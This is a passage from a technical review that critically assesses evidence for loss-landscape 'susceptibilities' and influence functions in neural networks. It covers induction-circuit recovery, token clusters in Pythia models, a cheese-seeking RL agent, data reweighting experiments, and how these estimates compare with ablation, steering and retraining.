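$$\hat\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi, \Delta L) + \langle\phi\rangle_C\left(\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle\Delta L\rangle_C\right).$$

The covariance describes the effect of changing the data if only this head could adapt. The remaining term arises because the formal observable is zero unless all other weights are exactly at their trained values, and changing the data changes the probability of that. This term contains $\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}$, which is the same for every head. In a quadratic approximation to the loss, this shared contribution is larger than the covariance by a factor that grows with the number of weights in the head. So a head's susceptibility to a token may depend more on how the whole network handles the token than on the head itself.

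Before analysing the estimates, the researchers standardise them for each head by subtracting the average over all tokens and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes anything that depends only on the head, as well as a constant factor that, as Elliott and Murfet explain, the theory includes but the estimator leaves out.

*Structural Inference* interprets a negative standardised value as expression, where the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as suppression, where the head hinders that prediction. When the value is negative, changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token too. This reading is loose because, after standardisation, a positive value may only mean that the token's loss rises less than a typical token's.

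### Recovering the induction circuit

The transformer in *Structural Inference* has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The researchers drew 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including computer code, court opinions, patents and mathematics problems, and estimated every head's susceptibility to every token. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer to look for a few patterns across heads that account for most of the variation between tokens.

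| Principal component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Main contrast between tokens | Contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | None: all heads are alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against all other heads |
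| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against various other tokens | Partly matches the heads involved in brackets |

Several of the same researchers had studied this model in 2024, partly by ablating its heads. They identified an induction circuit, which continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text. It consists of two induction heads in layer 1 and three heads in layer 0 that supply them with information about the previous and current tokens. Ablating the other six heads in layer 1 mainly harmed the prediction of common short phrases.

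The second principal component separated exactly these five heads from the other eleven. The researchers repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different random seeds, in which other heads had these roles. One had a single induction head, the first head of layer 1, and another had two, the second and the fourth. The second principal component picked out the induction circuit in all four models.

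This split is unlikely to be chance. If the sign of each head's contribution were random, eight heads would split correctly about once in 128 attempts. The researchers looked at three principal components, which makes a chance match somewhat more likely, but the split had to be correct in both layers of four models. They also repeated the analysis of the original model with ten new token samples and got similar results. That repetition tests the choice of tokens but not the sampled weights, although the models from other seeds did need new weight samples.

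It is less clear whether the method could have discovered the circuit on its own, because the researchers already knew which heads to look for and the relevant pattern accounts for only 0.39% of the variance in layer 1. The results can be ambiguous without such a clear match. For example, five heads have positive loadings on the third principal component. Earlier ablations had linked three of them to matching brackets, but the role of another is unclear.

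The first principal component may reveal little about individual heads. The researchers think it shows that the model has learned to divide text into words, and from the signs they infer that nearly every head also suppresses repeated sequences. The shared term in the estimator suggests a more mundane explanation. Tokens that end a word or repeat a name are easy to predict, so their loss has more room to rise when every weight fluctuates. That alone would give these tokens positive susceptibilities in all heads.

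### Agreement about circuits but not about tokens

The same researchers compared per-token susceptibilities with zero ablation, using one head from each layer and two datasets, GitHub code and mathematics problems. For each token, they measured how much ablating the head changed the loss. The correlation between this change and the token's susceptibility was negligible in all four combinations of head and dataset.

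They present this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. That may be true, but they would presumably have taken a high correlation as confirmation too, so this comparison was unlikely to count against the method. The test was also narrow, because neither head belongs to the induction circuit.

The lack of correlation is compatible with the recovery of the circuit, mainly because the circuit appears in only a small part of the variation. The squared correlations between a principal component and the eight heads of a layer average to the component's share of the variance. Even if the ablation effects had matched the second principal component perfectly, their typical correlation with a single head's susceptibilities would have been only $\sqrt{0.0039} \approx 0.06$ in layer 1 and $\sqrt{0.0183} \approx 0.14$ in layer 0. The pattern common to all heads would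 have hidden the match, so a fairer test would remove that pattern first.

For small fluctuations in the weights, the covariance depends on the curvature of a token's loss, whereas the effect of an ablation also depends on its slope. Suppose a head has one weight, whose deviation $v$ from its trained value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the average loss rises in proportion to $v^2$. The loss on one token is $2 + v$ and the loss on another is $2 + v^2$. The first token's loss has zero covariance with $v^2$, and the second's has a positive covariance. If ablating the head has the same effect as setting $v$ to $-1$, it lowers the loss on the first token by 1 and raises the loss on the second by 1.

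Zero ablation is a large change that can take the network off-distribution and trigger self-repair, while the local posterior covers only small changes that keep the loss low. There is therefore no particular reason to expect even a perfectly estimated susceptibility to predict the effect of ablation on one token. The induction result supports a weaker use, in which heads are grouped by their susceptibilities across many tokens and the groups are then ablated to find out what they do.

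Comparing susceptibilities with the network's weights worked no better. Multiplying a head's output matrix by the network's final matrix shows which tokens the head can promote or demote directly. The researchers expected each head to promote the tokens with negative susceptibilities, but they found almost no relationship in any of the 16 heads, so "expression" and "suppression" don't have their usual meaning of a direct effect on logits.

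### A correlation of 0.958

*Structural Inference* also reports a much higher correlation, which readers could mistake for a successful test. For every head and dataset, the researchers compared the overall susceptibility with the average per-token susceptibility. The correlation was 0.958 and the fitted slope was 9.794. They had expected a slope of 10 because the overall susceptibility used a mixture in which only a tenth of the text was new.

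Neither number comes from an intervention. The loss on a dataset is the average of the losses on its tokens, so the covariance with the dataset's loss is the average of the covariances with the token losses. With unlimited samples, the two numbers would agree exactly even if the sampler drew from the wrong distribution. The comparison shows that the code is consistent and that random error is fairly small, but not that either number predicts what would happen if someone changed the training data.

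The check justifies breaking an overall susceptibility down into tokens. On GitHub code, one head in layer 0 responded much more negatively than another, and its stronger response to spaces explained about a third of the gap in their negative totals. The breakdown also shows that a head with an overall susceptibility near zero can still be highly sensitive to individual tokens, because the positive and negative effects almost cancel out. On general web text, one head's positive susceptibilities added up to 128,026 and its negative ones to −130,095, over about 163,000 tokens.

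### Clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* applies the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, each with its preceding text. After standardising each head's values, they subtracted each token's average over the heads to remove the pattern all heads share. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens linked mostly to each other.

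They found 510 such clusters. Some clusters separate different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Others group different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". A language model wrote the labels and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their examples.

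So susceptibilities depend on how a token is used and not just on which token it is. The researchers go further and suggest that the two kinds of asterisk involve distinct mechanisms inside the model. No intervention in the study tests this, and their own theory leaves room for another explanation. It expresses a token's susceptibility as a sum over patterns in the data:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

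Here $\alpha$ labels patterns in contexts, $\beta$ labels patterns in the tokens that follow them, $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ is how strongly this token fits a pair of patterns, and $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair. The constant $\bar\chi$ centres the values. The fit depends only on the text, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar susceptibilities in any model. A cluster could therefore reflect a regularity in the Pile that the model responds to in some way, even if the model has no separate mechanism for it.

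The researchers checked the clusters against sparse autoencoder features. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on the tokens of other, randomly chosen clusters. By this standard, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. No features were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used features from the larger Pythia-70M, which may have affected the match rate. Clusters and features are not expected to correspond perfectly, because a token can activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster.

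Even a much higher rate would be weak evidence of cause and effect, because both methods are passive. If both detect regularities in the text, they can agree whether or not the network relies on those regularities for its predictions. To test that reliance, someone could retrain the model with less of the text behind one cluster, or ablate the heads that respond most to it, and check whether predictions worsen more on that cluster's tokens than on others.

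Tokens from the same cluster also stayed close together when the researchers computed their susceptibilities in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters directly in those models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of sampling so many weights. If that is the main reason, the lower count is due to the sampler rather than the models.

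### An agent that looks for cheese

The most extensive comparison with interventions uses a much simpler network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They replaced the loss with the regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own. The perturbation makes a certain starting position more common instead of adding texts to the training data. The network has six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, two fully connected layers, and a final layer that chooses the move.

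In one set of runs, the mouse and the cheese could start anywhere, so no direction had special status. Yet early in training, soon after the agents had learned to find the cheese, 79.2% of 101 runs showed one or two "distinguished" directions, which varied from run to run. For instance, when the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese, the susceptibilities might all be clearly lower than for diagonal positions. Elliott and colleagues suspected that the agent was using a simpler, more specialised computation for these positions, which would make the agent harder to steer away from the correct move.

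To test this, they recorded a layer's activations for a given position, then again with the cheese reflected to the other side of the mouse. They added increasing multiples of the difference between the two recordings until the agent no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. In the last three layers they tested, distinguished directions withstood larger multiples, by 0.073 to 0.080 on average over 79 runs. The second convolutional block showed no clear effect. In the first, distinguished directions withstood smaller multiples (−0.025), contrary to the prediction.

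These averages are highly statistically significant, with $p$-values below one in ten million for the last three layers, but they are less reliable as predictions about a single agent. In the second fully connected layer, the average difference was about 0.75 standard deviations and had the predicted sign in 76% of runs, so using susceptibilities to guess which directions would resist steering in a particular agent would give the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

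Changing the training distribution produced stronger effects. When a fifth of the starting positions had the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction became the only distinguished one in 60 of 100 runs. When the share was 30%, this happened in 77 of 100 runs, compared with 12.9% of runs under uniform training. The steering effect was also larger, averaging 2.27 standard deviations in the 60 successful runs, compared with 0.57 in uniformly trained agents with one distinguished direction. The training data therefore influences both the susceptibilities and the resistance to steering.

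Confounding is therefore possible, and another set of runs suggests that it occurs. In these runs, half of the training episodes had the cheese in the top-left corner. An agent that heads for that corner will often do well if the mouse starts to the right of the cheese or below it. These two directions resisted steering more than the opposite two, by 0.25 in the 41 runs where the susceptibilities singled them out and by 0.17 in the 63 runs where they did not. Most of the difference was predictable from the training distribution alone.

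The two measurements also diverged during training. Among the uniformly trained agents, the share of runs with a distinguished direction fell from 80 of 101 early on to 2 of 97 at the end. Yet the directions distinguished early on had become even harder to steer away from, with the difference rising from 0.076 to 0.127. Classifying directions by their susceptibilities at the end of training, even with a looser definition of "distinguished", gave a difference of 0.024, which was compatible with zero. An auditor who checked only the final susceptibilities would have concluded that the agent had come to treat all directions alike. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this tension but have no explanation for it.

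One experiment used susceptibilities to choose an intervention. In runs where 60% of episodes had random cheese positions, agents typically learned to head for the top-left corner before they learned to look for the cheese. Before they could do either reliably, a few unusual starting positions already had susceptibilities about four times as large as those of comparable positions. In these positions, the cheese was right beside the corner and the mouse was along the wall on the other side of it. Elliott and colleagues predicted that removing these positions would make it harder for agents to learn to find the cheese. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner.

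| Starting positions | Runs | Found the cheese reliably by checkpoint 5,000 | By the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the high-susceptibility positions | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Without the mirror-image positions | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |

The prediction was right, and the control makes it unlikely that removing any similar set of positions would have had the same effect. But someone who knew the game well might have picked these positions without computing anything, because an agent that heads for the corner from one of them ends up one step from the cheese. The experiment also removed the positions entirely and measured whether agents learned a new skill, whereas the theorem covers how slightly changing a position's frequency affects an average over weights near the current ones.

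Elliott and colleagues also tried to work backwards from a desired change in the agent's internal structure to the starting positions that should produce it. They describe the attempt as informal and say the results weren't clear enough to pursue.

A further check used the sampler to estimate the agent's average regret for each direction over sampled weights. Early in the final phase of training, the rank correlation between this regret and the susceptibilities was 0.77 for uniformly trained agents and 0.87 for those with 60% random positions. This supports the idea that the directions differ near the trained weights, but it is weaker evidence than steering because a mistake in the sampling could affect both quantities.

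### Sampler settings and the consistency theorem

The sampler's settings determine which distribution the samples come from and how accurately they represent it. These are the settings for per-token susceptibilities in the language models:

| Model | Spring strength $\gamma$ | $n\beta$ | Step size | Batch size | Chains | Samples per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 300 | 30 | 0.001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
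| Pythia-14M | 300 | 3 | 0.00001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 | 10 | 0.00001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

For the Pythia models, the researchers used a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and took dozens or hundreds of steps between samples. With $n\beta = 3$, the spring in Pythia-14M is stronger than the loss in every direction where the loss has a curvature below 100. In those directions, the sampled weights may reflect the general vicinity of $w^*$ more than which weights fit the data well.

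Each correlation is estimated from 400 samples of the weights. If the samples were independent, an estimate of a true correlation of zero would typically be off by about 0.05. Samples from the same chain are not independent, so the real error is probably larger. Every token also uses the same 400 samples, so tokens with similar losses will have similar errors, and adding more tokens won't average these errors away.

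Elliott and Murfet's consistency proof doesn't cover errors from the sampler. It also applies in the limit of infinite $n\beta$, and values of 3 to 30 are far from that limit. They cite earlier work showing that SGLD with a fixed step size has a bias that remains however long it runs. They also warn that the usual convergence guarantees probably don't apply to neural networks, whose loss has many flat directions.

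The experimental papers acknowledge much of this. *Structural Inference* names sampling quality as its main limitation and says the effect of the settings is poorly understood. *Towards Spectroscopy* adds that the clusters depend on the search settings, although reasonable variations gave similar results, and that all its models belong to one family trained on the same data. Elliott and colleagues did not systematically check whether their distinguished directions survive different sampler settings. They also point out that ordinary training doesn't draw weights from a Boltzmann distribution, so even perfect samples might not describe how a real agent learns.

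Almost all of this evidence comes from Timaeus, a research organisation that began in October 2023. Its researchers wrote the three experimental papers and the consistency proof, and some of them had earlier identified the induction circuit used as the benchmark. The same people therefore chose the sampler, its settings and the tests. This doesn't make the results wrong, but none of the comparisons with ablation, steering or altered training data described here comes from an outside group.

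## Tests that change the training data

A susceptibility exactly predicts the effect of one intervention, changing the training data slightly and letting the weights settle into the new local posterior. But developers who change the training data retrain the network, usually from scratch, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a similar algorithm. The match between covariance and response is a theorem for samples from the local posterior, but an empirical claim for retrained networks. Retraining is still a fairer test of a susceptibility than ablation, because it changes the data rather than an activation.

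### Turning susceptibilities into data weights

In *Patterning*, two researchers at Timaeus use susceptibilities in reverse. They choose a change in the network's internal structure and then compute which change in the data should produce it. Let $\mu$ be a list of averages they want to control, such as one observable for each attention head, and let $h$ list the weights of different pieces of text in training. If the matrix $\chi$ contains the susceptibility of every observable to every text, then a small change in the data gives, up to a constant factor,

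$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

There are many more texts than observables, so many different changes in the data would have the same predicted effect. The researchers choose the smallest one,

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. Suppose a single observable has a susceptibility of 3 to text A and 1 to text B, and the goal is to raise it by 1. Adding a third to the weight of A would work, and so would adding 1 to the weight of B. The pseudo-inverse adds 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B, which has the smallest sum of squares.

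With several observables, the matrix decomposes into pairs, each linking a pattern across heads to a pattern across texts with some strength $\sigma$. To move the heads along one pattern, the method reweights the texts along the paired pattern by an amount proportional to $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the reweighting is large, so the linear approximation is less reliable, and errors in estimating $\sigma$ have a large effect on the answer. If the target has no component along any of the linked patterns, no reweighting can produce it.

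### Strengthening and preventing the induction circuit

The researchers first applied this to the two-layer transformer whose second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. They scored about 4,000 training steps' worth of tokens on this component. Tokens with strongly negative scores mostly continued a sequence from earlier in the text. The researchers then trained new models on the same text for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept a weight of 1 for tokens with positive scores, and gave intermediate weights to tokens with scores in between.

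Four models were trained at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the relevant earlier tokens. Models trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

These results all go in the predicted direction, but none tests the predicted size. The researchers didn't calculate how much earlier the circuit should appear, and they couldn't have done so from the theorem, which concerns averages near a trained network and not the speed of learning from scratch. The effects were not proportional to the change in the data. In one model per setting, removing the tokens cut the second component's share of the variance from 2.96% to 0.98%, but weights of 2 and 4 gave 2.88% and 2.16%, no higher than normal.

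The experiment is also weak evidence that the susceptibilities were needed to find the tokens. Anyone who knows what induction heads do could have found similar tokens by searching the text for repeated sequences, and it isn't surprising that a model fails to learn a skill when its training doesn't reward it. None of the four settings reweighted a comparable number of unrelated tokens as a control. Removing the tokens also changed the susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention wasn't perfectly selective. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

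### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

A second experiment in *Patterning* is harder to explain by common sense. The task, taken from earlier work by other researchers, is to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't correctly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right with either of two rules. "Nested" checks the order of the parentheses, while "Equal-Count" only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

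To choose between the rules, the researchers used the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity. If the coefficient is $c$, halving the permitted rise in loss around the solution divides the volume of suitable weights by about $2^c$. When two solutions fit $n$ training examples equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient by odds of roughly $n^{\Delta c}$, where $\Delta c$ is the difference between the coefficients. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Data that makes either rule, Nested or Equal-Count, more complex should therefore favour the other.

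Each training string $x$ has one susceptibility near networks that use Nested, $\chi^{N}_x$, and another near networks that use Equal-Count, $\chi^{EQ}_x$. If these two lists of numbers are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudo-inverse formula for favouring Nested reduces to

$$dh_x \propto \chi^{EQ}_x - \chi^{N}_x.$$

The researchers computed this gap for 1,024 strings, averaging over the three models closest to each rule. The extremes were "almost nested" strings, which would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings, whose counts of opening and closing parentheses differ by two and whose running count of closing parentheses is higher for much of the string. Both rules reject both kinds of string. The researchers generated more than 18,000 new strings of each kind and put several copies of each into the training data in place of other incorrect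 strings. They trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Predicted effect on complexity | Measured effect on complexity | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nested becomes more complex | Nested became more complex, Equal-Count hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Equal-Count becomes more complex | Both became less complex, Nested much more so | 0.497 |

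Retraining changed the networks' behaviour in the intended direction both times. With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. But the susceptibilities directly predict the change in complexity, and that prediction had the wrong sign for "almost equal" strings. The models still moved towards Nested because its complexity fell further. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. This is plausible because they had replaced about two thirds of the incorrect strings.

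The result may also have a simpler explanation. An "almost equal" string often has too many closing parentheses early on, so a network that checks the order can easily reject it. An "almost nested" string has an error only in its last two characters, but a network that compares the totals of opening and closing parentheses can reject it. Someone might have thought of these strings without susceptibilities, though they are much less obvious than repeated sequences are for an induction circuit. The experiment therefore supports using susceptibilities to find candidate changes to the data, but not using them to predict how large the effects will be.

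### Classical influence functions

Statisticians studied a closely related problem decades earlier: how would a fitted model change if one training example had more weight? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought their answer to modern machine learning. Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the matrix of that loss's curvatures. Removing example $z$ changes the loss on a test example by approximately

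$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z(w^*).$$

The gradient of $\ell_z$ gives the direction in which the example was moving the weights. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives how far the weights move when the example is removed, which is further in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient of the test loss converts this movement into a change in the test loss.

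Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss on a number $x$ is $(w-x)^2/2$, so the best weight is the average of the data. If ten numbers average 5 and one of them is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the weight by $(5-14)/10 = -0.9$. The remaining nine numbers average 4, so the true change is −1. The error comes from treating the removal of a tenth of the data as a very small change.

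The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched retraining for logistic regression, which meets these conditions. They also tested an image classifier with 2,616 weights that hadn't finished training. Its loss had negative curvature in some directions, so they added a small constant to every curvature, a step called damping. For the 100 examples with the most predicted influence, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

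Predictions were much less accurate for larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared predicted and actual effects for many architectures. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for the small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a tiny network, with $H$ computed exactly, it was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it, so approximating $H$ wasn't the only cause of the failure. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15.

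The retraining method may explain some of these low numbers. To save computation, Basu and colleagues started from the trained weights and trained for a few more steps without the removed example. When they continued training on ImageNet without removing anything, the loss on one test image still changed by 0.679. Changes of that size would make the effect of removing a single image hard to detect. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that this retraining procedure is invalid for most applications of deep learning.

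### The intervention that influence functions predict

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from the one reached by continuing from the trained weights.
2. Damping holds the weights close to where they started.
3. If training stopped early, continuing it changes the network even when no example is removed.
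4. The formula is linear, but the true response isn't.
5. Software only approximates the multiplication by $H^{-1}$.

Researchers removed random training examples from several kinds of network and measured how far each part of the mismatch between influence functions and this intervention moved the networks' outputs. The first three parts dominated, and the third was the largest for a small transformer language model. These three arise from comparing influence functions with an intervention they don't describe, not from errors in calculation.

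Bae and colleagues then defined the intervention that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(w, w^*) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell_z(w) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained network's prediction. The second term raises the loss on the removed example, and the third is a spring that holds the weights near $w^*$. The network therefore tries to forget one example while keeping its other predictions the same, including its mistakes. These are the correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and three measured ones, for networks trained on handwritten digits:

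| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The values in the first two columns may be especially low because the removed examples were chosen at random, and most examples have little effect. Basu and colleagues also found much lower correlations for examples with low predicted influence. With only 20 removals per network, the differences between the low values probably mean little.

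Bae and colleagues correctly conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example. The high correlations in the last column only confirm that the linear approximation and the software are accurate, because the PBRF has the same damping and starting point as the influence estimate. A PBRF estimate can help find mislabelled examples, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a model would have learned a dangerous skill without certain documents in its training data.

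Later work has kept the PBRF as its standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats it as the quantity that its estimates approximate. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), on the influence of groups of examples, also uses the PBRF as its reference instead of the response of the reweighted training objective. Close agreement with the PBRF is not evidence that an estimate predicts the effect of retraining.

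### Bayesian influence functions

The covariance in the fluctuation–dissipation theorem gives another way to estimate influence, without inverting $H$. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ as

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j),$$

where the covariance is over weights sampled from the local posterior with SGLD. This is a susceptibility with the loss on a test example as its observable. A positive covariance therefore predicts that giving $i$ more weight in training would lower the loss on $j$.

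Near a minimum where the loss curves in every direction, the largest term of this covariance is the classical formula with damping equal to the strength of the local posterior's spring. The covariance also includes effects of curvature that the classical formula omits. But the spring and the restriction to one neighbourhood make these estimates differ from the results of ordinary retraining, much as damping and the starting point do for the classical formula.

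Kreer and colleagues tested their influence scores by retraining 100 networks on random subsets of the data, rather than removing one example at a time. For each subset, they predicted the loss on a test example by adding up the influence scores of the training examples in that subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Rank correlation measures whether the predictions are in the right order, so the LDS would stay the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large.

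The first test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The baselines were EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula; TRAK, which compresses the gradients before comparing them; and GradSim, which takes the dot product of two examples' gradients and ignores curvature. The covariance scored about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, and both beat TRAK and GradSim on average.

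However, the scores varied greatly between random seeds, and the different methods' scores mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Matching EK-FAC shows that sampling can replace matrix inversion in this setting, but not that either method predicts the results of retraining well.

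The second test used Pythia-14M, which they fine-tuned on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The covariance scored 0.110, half as high as EK-FAC and lower than GradSim, even though this was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings. Choosing the settings by their score makes the result look better than it would on a new task. Kreer and colleagues blame poor sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. They may be right, since the image results were stable across settings, but better sampling wouldn't remove the difference between the local posterior and retrained networks. All three scores are low, so none of these methods would be a reliable substitute for retraining.

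For some images, the covariance and EK-FAC even disagreed about the sign of an influence. The covariance indicated that training on oranges helped the model to recognise a lemon, while EK-FAC indicated that it hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, because oranges could help the model to recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell two fruits apart. Still, any specified change to the training data can't both raise and lower the average loss on the lemon, and retraining with more oranges would show which it does.

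Researchers have already used the method for other purposes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the method at successive points in training to compare the original response in a training example with an "aligned" version, testing which version's loss is more strongly correlated with the loss on a target. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariance to detect anomalies in a model's behaviour.

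### Does ordinary training reach a Boltzmann distribution?

Kreer and colleagues expect their covariance to predict the effects of retraining if SGD approximates Bayesian inference. *Patterning* relies on the same correspondence, which a footnote describes as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

It has some theoretical support. Under SGD with a constant learning rate, the model's parameters keep fluctuating because each step uses a different random batch of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) treats these fluctuating parameters as having a stationary distribution and shows how to tune SGD so that this distribution matches a Bayesian posterior as closely as possible. The tuning is essential because the stationary distribution depends on the learning rate, the batch size and any rescaling of the gradients, as *A Variational Analysis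 of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) explains.

One weight is enough to show why. Suppose the loss is $\lambda w^2/2$, the learning rate is $\eta$, and random batches add noise of variance $C$ to each gradient. For small steps, the variance of the weight settles at

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) \approx \frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}.$$

A Boltzmann distribution has variance $1/(n\beta\lambda)$, which matches the variance of SGD if $n\beta = 2/(\eta C)$. With many weights, a single learning rate can match every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 100, a Boltzmann distribution gives the flat direction 100 times the variance of the steep one. But if the noise variance is also 100 times larger in the steep direction, SGD gives both directions the same variance.

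Real networks can depart even further from equilibrium. Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu reported in 2021 that weights under SGD varied least in the flattest directions, the opposite of what a Boltzmann distribution would give. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued in 2018 that uneven noise makes the weights of deep networks tend to move in loops, which doesn't happen in equilibrium.

Scaling the loss also changes the gradient noise in SGD, which can reverse the sign of a response. Multiplying the loss by 1.1 narrows a Boltzmann distribution, so the average of $w^2$ falls by 9%. For SGD with the same learning rate, the curvature rises by a factor of 1.1 but the noise variance rises by a factor of 1.21, so the average of $w^2$ rises by 10%. A covariance from a perfect Boltzmann sampler would correctly predict the first result but predict the wrong sign for SGD.

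Such a covariance may still be useful for predicting SGD. If the new data instead adds a term to the loss that is proportional to the weight, the average weight moves with the minimum under both SGD and the Boltzmann distribution, whatever the noise. Predictions should therefore be more reliable for quantities that change roughly in proportion to the weights, as the loss on a test example often does. The susceptibility of an attention head is more prone to error because its observable is the rise in average loss, which depends on the square of the weights near a minimum.

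Some relations hold for SGD without a Boltzmann distribution. Sho Yaida derived several in 2018 that require only a stationary state. If $g$ is the gradient on a random batch, each step replaces $w$ with $w - \eta g$. In a stationary state the average of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ stays the same from one step to the next, and expanding the square gives

$$\langle w\cdot g\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle \lVert g\rVert^2\rangle.$$

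Researchers can record both sides of the relation during training to check whether the network could have reached a stationary state. But the relation doesn't predict how the network would respond to new data, and networks whose training ends early may never reach such a state.

To test the predicted size directly, researchers could continue training many copies of one trained network, half on the original data and half with one group of texts weighted 1% more heavily. Comparing the two halves would remove the effect of training for longer. If the average difference in the observable matched the covariance, and doubled when the extra weight rose to 2%, the local posterior would be a good stand-in for continued training. Repeating the comparison with networks trained from scratch would show whether the prediction also holds for the intervention developers usually have in mind.

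## Activation statistics compared with ablation and steering

Unlike susceptibilities, the statistics that interpretability researchers compute most often, such as a probe's accuracy or a feature's average activation, have no matching intervention. Researchers have therefore had to compare these statistics with ablation and steering case by case, with results ranging from almost no relation to close agreement.

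### Information that a model doesn't use

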